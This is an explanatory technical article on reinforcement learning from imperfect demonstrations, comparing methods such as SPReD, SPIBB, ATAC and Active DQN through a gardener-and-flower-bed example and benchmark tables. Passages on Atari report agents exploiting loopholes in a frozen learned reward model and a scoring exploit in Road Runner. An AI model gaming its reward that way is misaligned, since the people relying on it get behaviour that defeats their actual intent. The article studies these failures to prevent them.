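Zhu and colleagues also prove that both weights on an inferior demonstrated action fall to zero over time. The proof assumes that the critics' ratings converge to the optimal values, with no remaining uncertainty, and that the policy approaches the optimal one. Because it assumes that learning succeeds, the proof doesn't show that the weights cause that success.

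### What happens under complete ignorance

As uncertainty grows without limit, SPReD-P's weight tends to 0.5 and SPReD-E's to 0. The rule that requires separate ranges keeps the full cloning loss. A Q-filter doesn't treat this case differently and still decides by which value estimate happens to be higher.

Zhu and colleagues call both of their weights conservative under high uncertainty. SPReD-E is conservative about copying, but when it drops the cloning loss, the critic still pushes the actor towards actions with high average ratings, even though those ratings are then least reliable. The demonstrations continue to train the critic, so SPReD-E's learner then resembles DDPGfD, which had no imitation loss.

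The best default depends on what the designer knows about the demonstrator before training. Imitation is a sensible default when the demonstrator is a skilled operator and the robot could break its gripper, but imitating recordings of mostly random movements would reinforce bad actions until the critics had learned enough to rule them out. SPReD-P's default of 0.5 treats a demonstrated action as no more likely to be good than the learner's own, which understates the value of a skilled operator's recordings. None of these rules has a setting for the demonstrator's prior quality, although the designer can adjust the overall weight of the cloning loss.

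### Copying the baseline where samples are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, chose imitation as the default and proved a guarantee for it. Their method, SPIBB, starts from an existing policy $\pi_b$, the baseline, and a fixed dataset that the baseline collected. It counts how often each action $a$ appears in each state $s$. Where the count $N(s,a)$ is below a threshold $N_{\min}$, the new policy copies the baseline's probability:

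$$\pi(a\mid s)=\pi_b(a\mid s)\quad\text{if } N(s,a)<N_{\min}$$

The rest of the probability goes to the highest-rated action with enough samples. SPIBB then recalculates the Q-values for the new policy and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. ("Bootstrapping" in the name means falling back on the baseline.)

Laroche and colleagues give this example of one update in a state with four actions:

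| Action | Estimated value | Enough samples? | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | No | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An ordinary learner would always take action 4. SPIBB leaves that action's probability at 20% because its high estimated value rests on too little data, and it leaves action 1's probability unchanged for the same reason. The average estimated value rises from 2.6 to 3.0. The looser variant can reduce the probability of a rarely sampled action but not increase it, which raises the average to 3.2.

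The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's true performance is no more than $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\min}}\log\frac{2|S||A|2^{|S|}}{\delta}}-\text{estimated gain}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and the estimated gain is the improvement over the baseline, as estimated from the dataset. The result requires finitely many states and actions, a baseline with known probabilities, and data collected by that baseline.

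The bound is also very loose. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid with 25 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. With $N_{\min}=20$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first term of $\zeta$ is about 128, while the maximum return is 1, so the theorem rules out nothing. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million samples of each state-action pair the policy can change. The case for using SPIBB in practice therefore depends on the experiments.

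On the grid, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. A move went in the intended direction only 75% of the time. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets of each size and looked at the average result and the worst 1%. An ordinary learner improved on the baseline on average but fairly often learned a disastrous policy, even from large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in a dataset, and one lucky outcome could make such an action look excellent. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline in nearly all settings, even in the worst 1% of runs. The looser variant did better still, despite having no guarantee, probably because a competent baseline's rare actions tend to be poor.

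On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, the ordinary learner beat SPIBB on small datasets because SPIBB kept copying the baseline's actions when almost any change would have been an improvement. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

A count threshold is a rough substitute for a measure of uncertainty. If single outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the uncertainties in the opening example correspond to 25 trials of the demonstrated action and about six of the learner's. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB copies the baseline. After four more trials of the learner's action with the same averages, it would allow the switch, although the demonstrated action would still have about a 30% chance of being better. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) introduced a variant, Soft-SPIBB, and reports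 that it improved both safety and average performance at the original method's best threshold.

SPIBB is harder to apply to a human demonstrator, whose action probabilities have to be estimated from the recordings. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, SPIBB cannot override it, because the alternatives have neither samples nor baseline probability. Exact states also rarely repeat in continuous control, so for a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues counted nearby states as partial matches. SPIBB did better than the baseline there and an ordinary deep Q-learner did worse, but the approach needs a measure of distance that makes sense for the task.

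### Being pessimistic about the difference

Ordinary pessimism lowers the rating of each uncertain action. In the opening example, comparing the lower ends of the two ranges gives a tie at 0.40. If the demonstrated action were rated 0.60 ± 0.3 and the rival 0.50 ± 0.1, the lower ends would be 0.30 and 0.40. The learner would then override the demonstrated action, despite its higher average rating, merely because that rating was less certain. This could happen after the learner had practiced its own route for a long time.

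Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, are instead pessimistic about the difference between the learner and the policy that produced the data. In their method, ATAC, the critic looks for ratings that fit the data while making the actor look as bad as possible compared with that policy. For a critic $f$, the actor's apparent advantage over the recorded actions is

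$$L(\pi,f)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[f(s,\pi(s))-f(s,a)\big]$$

The critic minimizes $L(\pi,f)+\beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi,f)$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared gap between the critic's ratings and their bootstrapped targets. The actor then maximizes $L$ against this critic.

Copying the data's policy gives an advantage of zero whatever the critic's ratings, so the actor always has a safe option. It departs from that policy only if it still comes out ahead under the least favorable critic. The proof takes three steps:

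1. The actor's true Q-values fit the targets exactly, so for them $\mathcal{E}=0$ and $L$ equals the actor's true gain over the data's policy, times $1-\gamma$.
2. The critic searches for the minimum, so its value of $L$ can't be higher than this.
3. The actor can get at least zero by copying. The best actor's true gain is therefore at least zero as well.

This holds for any $\beta \ge 0$. With $\beta=0$, the critic ignores rewards and ATAC is a kind of imitation. Raising $\beta$ penalizes the critic more for contradicting the recorded rewards, which gives the actor more room to improve. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at zero and raising $\beta$ gradually while testing the result. In their clearest benchmark comparison, ATAC beat the data's policy for settings from 0.01 to 10, whereas ordinary pessimism worked only within a narrow range.

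The proof assumes unlimited data, a class of critics that contains the true Q-values of every policy considered, and an actor that can represent the data's policy and finds the exact optimum. It also concerns total reward averaged over the task, so the actor may still wrongly override the demonstrator in one state if it gains enough in others. *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a neural network version in which the critic may be any function whose error $\mathcal{E}$ stays below a limit. According to the paper, practical algorithms solve this problem only approximately.

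With a single state and two independent ranges, relative pessimism is the same as requiring that the ranges not overlap. In the opening example, the least favorable critic puts the learner's action at 0.40 and the demonstrated one at 0.60, so the actor copies the demonstrator. The two rules differ when the critics' errors are correlated. If every plausible critic rates the learner's action 0.10 higher and they disagree only about how good the state is, the ranges can overlap, but the least favorable difference is still +0.10, so relative pessimism allows the override.

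### When reward data is worth more than copying

Rashidinejad and colleagues, in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), analyzed a learner that picks the action whose estimated value has the highest lower bound. With $N$ samples from a near-expert, its shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, compared with the usual $1/\sqrt N$ for offline reinforcement learning. A hundred times as much data therefore cuts the shortfall a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The researchers also prove that, in some simple settings, this pessimistic rule adapts to the quality of the data, so users don't have to specify in advance whether the demonstrator is an expert.

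Kumar, Hong and colleagues examined in 2022 when offline reinforcement learning should be preferred to cloning. In their analysis, reinforcement learning does better on long tasks where only a few states require a precise action. Cloning puts equal weight on matching the demonstrator in every state, while a value estimate can show which states matter. They also argue that a reinforcement learner given enough noisy, suboptimal data can do better than a clone of an expert, because the noise shows what happens after other actions.

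### Treating the demonstrator's choice as evidence

In the methods described so far, the critic's ratings determine how much to trust the demonstrator. Bayesian Q-learning also lets the demonstrator's choice change the ratings. In a 2021 McGill University thesis, *Bayesian Q-learning from Imperfect Expert Demonstrations*, Fengdi Che developed a version for games and other tasks with a fixed list of actions. Zhu and colleagues describe this version as using variance estimates to weight the demonstrator's guidance.

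As a simplified model, suppose the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\eta Q}$, so that it usually prefers better actions but sometimes errs. The constant $\eta$ measures the demonstrator's reliability. Its choices are random when $\eta=0$ and almost always optimal when $\eta$ is large. If the learner's beliefs about the two Q-values are independent and normally distributed, Bayes' rule shifts the mean of each in proportion to its variance.

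With $\eta=5$, seeing the demonstrator's choice once raises the demonstrated action's rating in the opening example from 0.50 to about 0.52 and lowers the rating of the learner's action from 0.60 to about 0.50. The second change is four times as large because the variance for the learner's action is four times as large. The demonstrated action now has the higher rating, so the learner imitates the demonstrator. If the standard deviations were ten times smaller, the ratings would hardly change and the learner would override the demonstrator.

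This approach makes trust in the demonstrator an explicit setting, $\eta$, that someone has to choose. The learner will copy the demonstrator's mistakes if $\eta$ is too high and ignore good advice if it is too low. The learner must also count each recorded choice as evidence only once, even though a replay buffer may sample the same step hundreds of times. Otherwise, a single mistake by the demonstrator would look like a firm preference.

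### Asking for a demonstration

If the demonstrator is still available, the learner can request demonstrations where it is uncertain. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) introduced Active DQN for this purpose. At each step, the learner requests help if its uncertainty is higher than it was at a set proportion of recent steps, so the threshold adjusts as its uncertainty falls. The demonstrator then provides five consecutive actions, and the learner trains on them with DQfD's margin loss.

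One of its two uncertainty measures takes ten sets of Q-values from a single network, turns each set into action probabilities, and calculates how much these differ. If two sets give a pair of actions the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), the measured disagreement is almost 90 times as large as for (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). The sets prefer different actions in both cases, but in the second the choice hardly matters, so an expert's help is more useful elsewhere. The other measure adds learned random noise to the network's last layer and uses the resulting variance in the preferred action's value.

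Chen and colleagues tested Active DQN on four small control tasks with imperfect programmed experts. The table shows the median number of steps, over 20 runs, needed to solve three of them. "Random requests" means asking at random moments with the same budget.

| Task and uncertainty measure | No demonstrations | Random requests | Active DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, disagreement | 57,000 | 31,000 | 25,000 |
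| Mountain Car, disagreement | 210,000 | 100,000 | 85,000 |
| Lunar Lander, disagreement | 260,000 | 217,500 | 205,000 |
| Acrobot, noise | 114,000 | 55,000 | 8,000 |
| Mountain Car, noise | 190,000 | 170,000 | 230,000 |
| Lunar Lander, noise | 355,000 | 160,000 | 47,500 |

Random requests achieved most of the improvement seen with the disagreement measure. The noise measure helped much more on two tasks but was worse than random on Mountain Car. Uncertainty can therefore improve the timing of requests, but the measure has to suit the task.

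Active DQN uses uncertainty only to decide when to ask the expert for an action. The margin loss then favors that action even if the learner's own was better. On Lunar Lander, learning from a weak expert with a consistent policy led to final scores close to those reached with a perfect expert. Active DQN learned more slowly and finished with a lower score when an otherwise perfect expert took random actions 40% of the time.

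### When the critics agree and are wrong

Disagreement among the members of a critic ensemble can understate their error because it doesn't capture errors they share. Suppose the members share an error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each also has its own independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. They will disagree by about 0.05 while their typical error is about 0.30, so uncertainty ranges based on their disagreement will be about six times too narrow. Adding members improves the estimate of the 0.05 but doesn't help detect the shared error.

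SPReD's ten critics can share errors because they train on the same batches and learn towards the same target. If the target uses too high a value for the next state, they all learn the same inflated value. Suppose the learner's action is worth 0.45 but the target gives 0.60, while the demonstrated action is correctly rated 0.50. Once the ratings have converged to within 0.01, SPReD-P gives the demonstration almost no weight, and every other rule in the earlier table overrides it too.

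Zhu and colleagues defend shared batches on the grounds that they take much less computation, and cite earlier work suggesting that different starting weights provide enough variety. Chen and colleagues share data between their sets of Q-values for the same reason. Different starting weights help with unfamiliar actions, where training has not yet forced the critics to agree, but not with an error in the target itself. Small ensembles are a separate problem, since two ratings give a very noisy estimate of the interquartile range. On a pick-and-place task, SPReD-E succeeded 15% of the time with two critics and 89% with ten.

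*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that a penalty meant to make value estimates pessimistic can have the opposite effect when critics share targets. Many offline methods subtract a penalty for disagreement between critics from a target and train every critic towards the result. Alternatively, each critic can learn from its own target, with the penalty applied only at the end. In both cases, the final rating is the critics' average minus their standard deviation.

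The difference comes from how a network generalizes. Raising its rating for one action can lower its rating for another. Suppose that the critics' own errors on actions A and B are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4, and that each change in the rating of B passes to A multiplied by −0.45. With shared targets, B's penalty of 0.4 reaches A with its sign reversed, and A's total penalty is

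$$0.1-0.45\times0.4=-0.08$$

A negative penalty is a bonus, so uncertainty about B has made A look better. With separate targets, the errors themselves spread before anyone measures the disagreement, and the penalty is

$$\sqrt{0.1^2+(0.45\times0.4)^2}\approx0.21$$

A standard deviation can't be negative, so this penalty never becomes a bonus.

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general result for infinitely wide networks evaluating a fixed policy. They also ran 1,000 simulations with simple linear critics and random data, and 221 produced a bonus. They designed this setting to expose the flaw, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often it happens on a robot. Their own method, MSG, trains fully separate critics, each with its own targets. It clearly outperformed earlier methods at guiding a simulated four-legged robot through mazes, and ensembles that save computation by sharing parts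 of a network did not match it. SPReD does not subtract its ensemble's disagreement from its targets, so the proof does not apply to it directly, but its ten critics lack the independence that MSG relies on.

Critics with separate targets still learn from the same recordings and the same reward. If no operator tried a low path over the tower, all the critics have to extrapolate, and networks of the same design may extrapolate in the same direction. The critics also can't detect anything the reward omits, such as how hard the gripper squeezes.

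## Demonstrations that carry constraints missing from the reward

A critic can value every action correctly and still override a demonstrator who was right. Suppose a robot learns to carry tools to a shed from recordings of a gardener. The gardener walks ten steps around a flower bed, while the straight line across it takes six. The reward is 1 on arrival, and a discount factor of 0.95 applies to every step after the first, so the two routes are worth

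$$0.95^{9}\approx 0.63\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^{5}\approx 0.77$$

An exact critic assigns a higher value to the straight line than to the demonstrator's route around the flowers. A Q-filter therefore drops the cloning loss where the two routes split, and the robot learns to walk over the flowers.

If trampling the flowers does more than about 0.14 of harm in the same units, the gardener's route is better and the override is wrong. Otherwise, the robot is right to go straight across. The critic can't distinguish the two cases because their rewards are the same. The threshold also depends on the discount factor, and would fall to about 0.04 with a factor of 0.99.

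### Why a better critic doesn't help

Let $\Delta$ be the extra reward that the learner's action earns over the demonstrated one, and let $\kappa$ be the extra harm it does that the reward leaves out. The filter overrides the demonstrator whenever $\Delta>0$, but people would want an override only when $\Delta>\kappa$. The override is wrongful when

$$0<\Delta<\kappa$$

The filter discards the demonstration at steps where the gardener gives up reward to protect the flowers, so the learner stops imitating the gardener when the demonstration shows a constraint the reward leaves out. It keeps the demonstration where the gardener's choice also earns the most reward, but the learner could have found that action from the reward alone.

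More data makes this worse because it shrinks the critic's errors. If the errors on the two routes are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3, the critic rates the straight line higher 63% of the time. This rises to 84% with a standard deviation of 0.1, and to 100% with no error. A critic ensemble doesn't help, because all its members learn from the same reward and converge to 0.77. Both of SPReD's weights on the gardener's action then fall to zero. SPIBB would copy the gardener while it had few samples of the straight line, but that protection would disappear as it gathered more through practice.

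Methods that override the demonstrator less readily do better when demonstrations carry constraints missing from the reward. In Gao and colleagues' grid world, DQfD never left the longer demonstrated path. That was a failure in their task, but it would be an advantage if the shorter path crossed a flower bed and the reward didn't penalize trampling it.

Advantage-weighted cloning can't learn to cross the bed if no recording shows it. But suppose one recording in ten comes from a careless helper who walks straight across it. At a temperature of 0.05, the weights raise the probability of crossing from 10% to 66%.

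### Score exploits and natural movement

A learner's solution can differ greatly from its demonstrator's, as in the Atari game Road Runner. Hester and colleagues report that learning programs typically reach superhuman scores there through a scoring exploit very unlike human play. The best human episode scored 20,200. DQfD outscored the learner without demonstrations for the first 36 million steps and matched it afterwards, which suggests that it found the exploit too, although Hester and colleagues don't say so directly.

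This is weak evidence of a broken constraint. The human may have avoided the exploit because it isn't how people play the game, or may not have known about it. Road Runner also had the smallest set of recordings, 5,574 steps, or about six minutes of play, so the margin loss had few states in which to discourage the exploit.

The simulated hands trained by Rajeswaran and colleagues better illustrate what demonstrations can add. Hands trained on reward alone gripped the hammer strangely, used the wrist oddly to unlatch the door, and in one case picked up the ball with a finger position that the researchers call socially unacceptable. Hands trained with DAPG moved much more like human hands.

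Rajeswaran and colleagues trained hands to move one ball, then tested them on balls of other sizes and weights. The hand trained on reward alone often failed with unfamiliar balls, while the one trained with demonstrations was considerably more robust. The researchers attribute this to human strategies that are robust but hard to express as a reward.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The hands without demonstrations trained on a different, hand-designed reward, which may have caused some of the odd movements. The researchers also judged naturalness from video because they had no measure for it. The result still suggests that some of a demonstrator's habits can survive after the imitation term has faded. This is most likely for habits that reduce reward only slightly, because removing them would gain the learner little. The gardener's detour reduces reward by 0.14, so once the imitation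 loss had faded, nothing would keep the robot from crossing the flowers.

### Demonstrations beside a learned reward

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a learner without access to the game score. Its reward came from a second network, the reward model, which they trained on comparisons between pairs of 1.7-second clips. In most experiments, a program made the comparisons using the true score, so the researchers could check whether the learned reward was right. The learner was a version of DQfD that used the same human recordings as the original.

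They then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new learners on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new learners found loopholes that sharply raised the predicted reward while the true score collapsed.

Ibarz and colleagues don't say whether these new learners had the recordings. Their standard learner keeps the demonstrations and the margin loss throughout training. If the new learners did too, the margin loss was too weak to prevent the exploits, and a rough calculation shows why it might have been. The predicted rewards had a standard deviation of 0.05, so an exploit that earns one standard deviation above average at every step gains a discounted total of $0.05/(1-0.99)=5$. That is far more than the lead of about 1 that a rival action needed in the two-action calculation for DQfD.

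In this experiment, the loopholes did not persist when the reward model kept learning during training, because the annotator could mark the new behavior as bad once it appeared and so correct the reward.

The submarine game Seaquest is closer to the flower bed example, because a good player has to surface regularly. Ibarz and colleagues joined the games into one continuous episode and replaced the end of each game with a small penalty. Their learner never learned to surface, which they attribute to the extra shooting time outweighing the penalty. The human recordings averaged 74,374 points, so the demonstrator must have surfaced often. With those recordings and the learned reward, the learner scored about 500. DQfD trained on the true score reached 12,400, so the game's difficulty accounts for part of the gap between the learner and the human.

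Ibarz and colleagues also used the demonstrations to change the reward. They paired clips of the human with clips of the learner's early play and automatically labeled the human's as better. This improved results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye but worsened them in Breakout, because the human had never tunnelled behind the wall and the labels trained the reward model to favor weaker play.

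Phasing out the margin loss produced a similar split. Scores rose in Enduro, where the human played poorly, and fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The drop is consistent with the recordings containing something that the learned reward lacked. But in those two games the recordings also show where the rewards are, so the result doesn't establish that a constraint was involved.

Human feedback can also overcorrect. In Montezuma's Revenge, human annotators marked down clips in which the player died, although dying carries no penalty in the game's score, and the learner became passive.

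### When the demonstrator can see more

A demonstrator may also give up apparent reward because of something the learner can't observe. Suppose the gardener goes around only when the ground is flooded, and the robot's camera doesn't show water. If the robot tries to cross a flooded bed, it gets stuck and earns nothing. If the bed floods on 10% of days, the straight line is worth $0.9\times0.77\approx0.70$ on average, which is still more than the 0.63 for going around. So the critic overrides the gardener, and the robot gets stuck one day in ten.

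As in the first case, the gardener walks around and the critic rates crossing higher. Here, though, the reward is complete, and without a water sensor, the robot's better route is to cross every day. If the flooding rate were above about 19%, it should go around every day instead. Hester and colleagues raise the possibility that their Atari demonstrator used information missing from the learner's input.

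Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, give an example in which imitation fails badly because the teacher knows something the student can't see. A player faces four doors. The first needs a long code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change at random. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. A student who imitates the teacher without knowing this learns to open one of the three at random, and gets about −0.67 on average instead of the 1 it could get by learning the code.

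They prove that whenever several situations look the same to the student, perfect imitation gives it the average of the teacher's choices in those situations. A critic trained only on the recordings would also be wrong. It would value opening any of the three doors at 2, because every door the teacher opened gave a reward of 2. Practice would correct this, and the resulting override would be justified.

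Their method, ADVISOR, trains an extra policy purely to imitate the teacher from what the student can observe. The student's loss in state $s$ is

$$w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}}+\big(1-w(s)\big)\,L_{\text{reward}}$$

where $w(s)$ is near 1 if the extra policy reproduces the teacher's action well and near 0 if it doesn't. Weihs and colleagues tested it on thirteen simulated tasks and report that it outperformed imitation alone, reward alone, and combinations of the two in sequence or in parallel.

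ADVISOR doesn't compare the values of actions. If the gardener always walks around the bed, the extra policy can predict this perfectly, so the robot keeps imitating and stays off the flowers. It would also copy a pointless detour if the gardener made it every time.

### Inferring the constraint

When the critic rates another action above the one a competent demonstrator chose, the higher-rated action may violate a constraint missing from the reward. A Q-filter instead treats the rating as evidence that the demonstrated action is worse, so the learner doesn't imitate it.

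*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) shows how to calculate which constraint best explains the routes a person took. It assumes that the person chooses each permitted route with probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the route's total reward. A constraint removes some routes and makes the remaining ones more likely. The best single constraint is therefore the one that removes routes with the greatest total probability without removing any the person took.

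In the garden, let the reward be −1 per step and suppose there are only two routes. Without a constraint, the chance of going around is

$$\frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-10}+e^{-6}}\approx1.8\%$$

If the flower bed is forbidden, the chance of a detour is 100%, so one recorded detour favors the constraint by a factor of about 56. For a gardener who cares less about distance, with a reward of −0.25 per step, the factor is only 3.7 for one detour but about 700 for five.

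The algorithm adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next would improve the explanation too little. Scobee and Sastry tested it on 16 volunteers who walked past an obstacle on the floor. They first estimated the walkers' ordinary preferences from walks through the empty space. The algorithm then found the obstacle in the middle of the floor, but missed some of the squares it covered and wrongly marked three others as forbidden.

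The algorithm needs demonstrations without a single violation. If one recording shows a helper crossing the flower bed, the algorithm can no longer infer that the bed is forbidden. It also needs a limited list of possible constraints. Without one, the most likely explanation is that everything the demonstrator didn't do is forbidden. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to settings with an element of chance, where it also estimates how much risk the demonstrator accepts. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on the same formulation.

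*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem of forbidding too much. It uses recordings of several tasks with different rewards but the same constraints. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had also explored this idea. If the gardener crosses the lawn on the way to the gate and the gravel on the way to the pond, the robot can rule out constraints against crossing either. The flower bed remains a candidate because the gardener avoids it on every errand.

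Their training method is a two-player game. One player chooses constraints that the learner violates more than the demonstrator does, and the other searches for the policy that earns the most reward while satisfying them. For a single task, they prove that some round of the game yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint only slightly more. This excess shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among those the first player can choose.

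This guarantee holds even if the learner doesn't identify the exact constraint, which is much harder to do. One sufficient condition in the paper for exact identification requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, each of which would earn more reward if the constraint were lifted. A grid with 25 squares and four actions would need 100 such policies to meet this condition. Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems. Their tests are in simulation.

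A cruder solution is to treat everything outside the recordings as unsafe, which is close to what Hu and colleagues did when they limited their robot's movements. Designers can apply this rule without knowing what the demonstrator was avoiding, but it also rules out better routes that the recordings don't include.

### Repairing demonstrations against a written rule

Demonstrations don't have to carry a constraint that someone can write down. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (Puranic, Baras and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal language for rules such as "reach the goal and never hit an obstacle". For each demonstration that breaks the rule, an optimizer looks for the closest path that obeys it and that a simple model of the vehicle could follow. The learner then gets a bonus for staying near the repaired paths, plus a reward from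 a program that monitors compliance.

In simulation, two robots had to reach two goals among obstacles. The 50 recordings came from a learner trained with no penalty for collisions. Both the new method and a learner with an expert-designed reward reached the goals every time, but the new method had a 47% lower rate of obstacle costs. With a single robot, the two methods had similar obstacle costs. The monitor's reward also discouraged collisions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the repaired paths.

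Here the method uses the written rule to correct the demonstrator, so it can't discover a rule that nobody wrote. If the specification left out the flowers, a recording of the gardener's detour would pass through unchanged. The bonus for staying near the recording wouldn't protect the flowers for long. In the form Puranic and colleagues use, the learner gains the bonus by moving towards a recorded position and loses it by moving away. This doesn't change which policies are optimal, so a learner that found the optimal policy would still cross the flower bed.

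The repair tool also works only offline and needs an approximate model of the vehicle. When the obstacles move between episodes, a path that was safe in one layout may be a poor guide in another.

### Charging for every departure

Penalizing divergence from the demonstrator's policy doesn't require anyone to write down or infer the constraints missing from the reward. One example is the KL penalty from which advantage weighting is derived, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

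In practice, the reference is usually a clone, which gives some probability even to actions the demonstrator never took. The next table shows how often the robot would cross the flowers, given the straight line's advantage of 0.14.

| Clone's probability of crossing | Robot's probability, $\beta=0.1$ | Robot's probability, $\beta=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 99% |
| 1% | 4% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 12% |

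The protection depends heavily on how small the clone's probability is, and the recordings provide little evidence for distinguishing 1% from 0.01%. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty no longer reliably constrains a capable learner when the reference policy is only a model that predicts a trusted demonstrator.

A penalty on action probabilities may also apply only to the robot's first step onto the flower bed. From there, the clone has no recordings to follow and may well head straight for the shed too, so the robot's remaining steps would add no penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends penalizing differences in which states and actions the two policies reach overall, which counts every step on the flowers.

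Either penalty also applies to harmless improvements. If the gardener never took a shortcut over bare paving, the robot's penalty for taking it is as large as for crossing the flowers. Someone has to choose a single $\beta$ that suits both cases.

### Telling a constraint from a mistake

Most methods that override demonstrators exist because demonstrators often make mistakes. The shoelace-threading robot of Li, Ma and colleagues did better without its operators' setbacks, and SCAPE's learner was right to reject a crushing grip. A learner that assumed a hidden rule whenever a demonstrator gave up reward would preserve such mistakes.

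The discount factor adds to the problem because it penalizes delay, which the demonstrator may not mind. A gardener who is in no hurry loses nothing by walking around the flowers, so the detour is weak evidence of how much the flowers matter.

Repeated demonstrations help to distinguish a rule from a mistake. Suppose a gardener who is protecting the flowers walks around them 98% of the time, while one who isn't does so 20% of the time. If the robot's designers start with a 10% belief that the gardener is protecting the flowers, one detour raises it to 35%, and three detours in three walks raise it to 93%. But a gardener who has never noticed the short way would also go around every time. More recordings of the same errand can't distinguish these two explanations, so the designers need other kinds of data.

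| Reason for the detour | Pattern in the recordings | Useful test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the flowers | Detours on every errand that passes the bed | Record the errand with the bed empty | Add a cost or a constraint |
| Seeing a flood that the robot can't | Detours on some days, for no reason visible to the robot | Add a water sensor and see whether it predicts the detours | Keep the sensor and train again |
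| Making a mistake | Occasional detours, sometimes with a correction on the way | Record more walks | Override |
| Not knowing the short way | Detours every time | Show the gardener the short way | Override if the gardener switches |

Scobee and Sastry's experiment shows the value of the first test, because the volunteers' walks through the empty space gave the algorithm something to compare with. The most direct test is to show a person both routes and ask which is better. Ibarz and colleagues used comparisons like this in their Atari experiments, but their human annotators mislabeled 5% to 10% of the pairs, and a 1.7-second clip might end before the damage was visible.

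When no test is possible, the decision depends on the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. If $p$ is the probability that the gardener is protecting the flowers and $c$ is the harm from trampling them, crossing is worthwhile on average only if

$$p\,c<0.14$$

After one detour, with $p$ at 35%, the robot should cross if the harm would be 0.3 and go around if it would be 1. The critic can supply the 0.14, but a person has to estimate $c$.

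## Benchmark results with imperfect demonstrations

Researchers usually compare these methods by training each in simulation for a fixed number of steps and then counting how often it completes the task. One of the broadest recent comparisons accompanied SPReD, which Zhu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025.

### SPReD against earlier methods

In five of the eight tasks, a robot arm pushes, slides, lifts or stacks blocks. In the other three, a robot hand turns a block, an egg or a pen to a target orientation. The demonstrations came from trained programs, with added noise for some tasks. Each task had 100 demonstrations, except three-block stacking, which had 1,000.

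The table shows success rates in percent after one million steps of practice, or ten million for stacking. The ensemble Q-filter bases its on-off decision on the average of ten critics. The AWAC column gives the best of three versions.

| Task | Demonstrations | TD3 (none) | Q-filter | Ensemble Q-filter | RLPD | AWAC | SPReD-P | SPReD-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 20 | 30.4 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 96.8 | 28.0 | 97.6 | 98.4 |
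| Slide | 53 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 16.0 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 24.0 |
| Pick and place | 49 | 8.0 | 60.8 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 48.8 | 83.2 | 88.8 |
| Stack two blocks | 100 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 84.0 | 92.0 |
| Stack three blocks | 100 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 | 38.4 |
| Turn a block | 86 | 7.2 | 76.0 | 85.6 | 1.6 | 14.4 | 86.4 | 83.2 |
| Turn an egg | 39 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
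| Turn a pen | 37 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 21.6 | 28.8 |

Each figure averages five runs of 25 test attempts, so one attempt changes it by 0.8 percentage points. On the block-turning task, the ensemble Q-filter beat SPReD-E by three attempts out of 125 and lost to SPReD-P by one. On two-block stacking, SPReD-E succeeded 115 times and the ensemble Q-filter 18 times, a gap too large to be due to chance.

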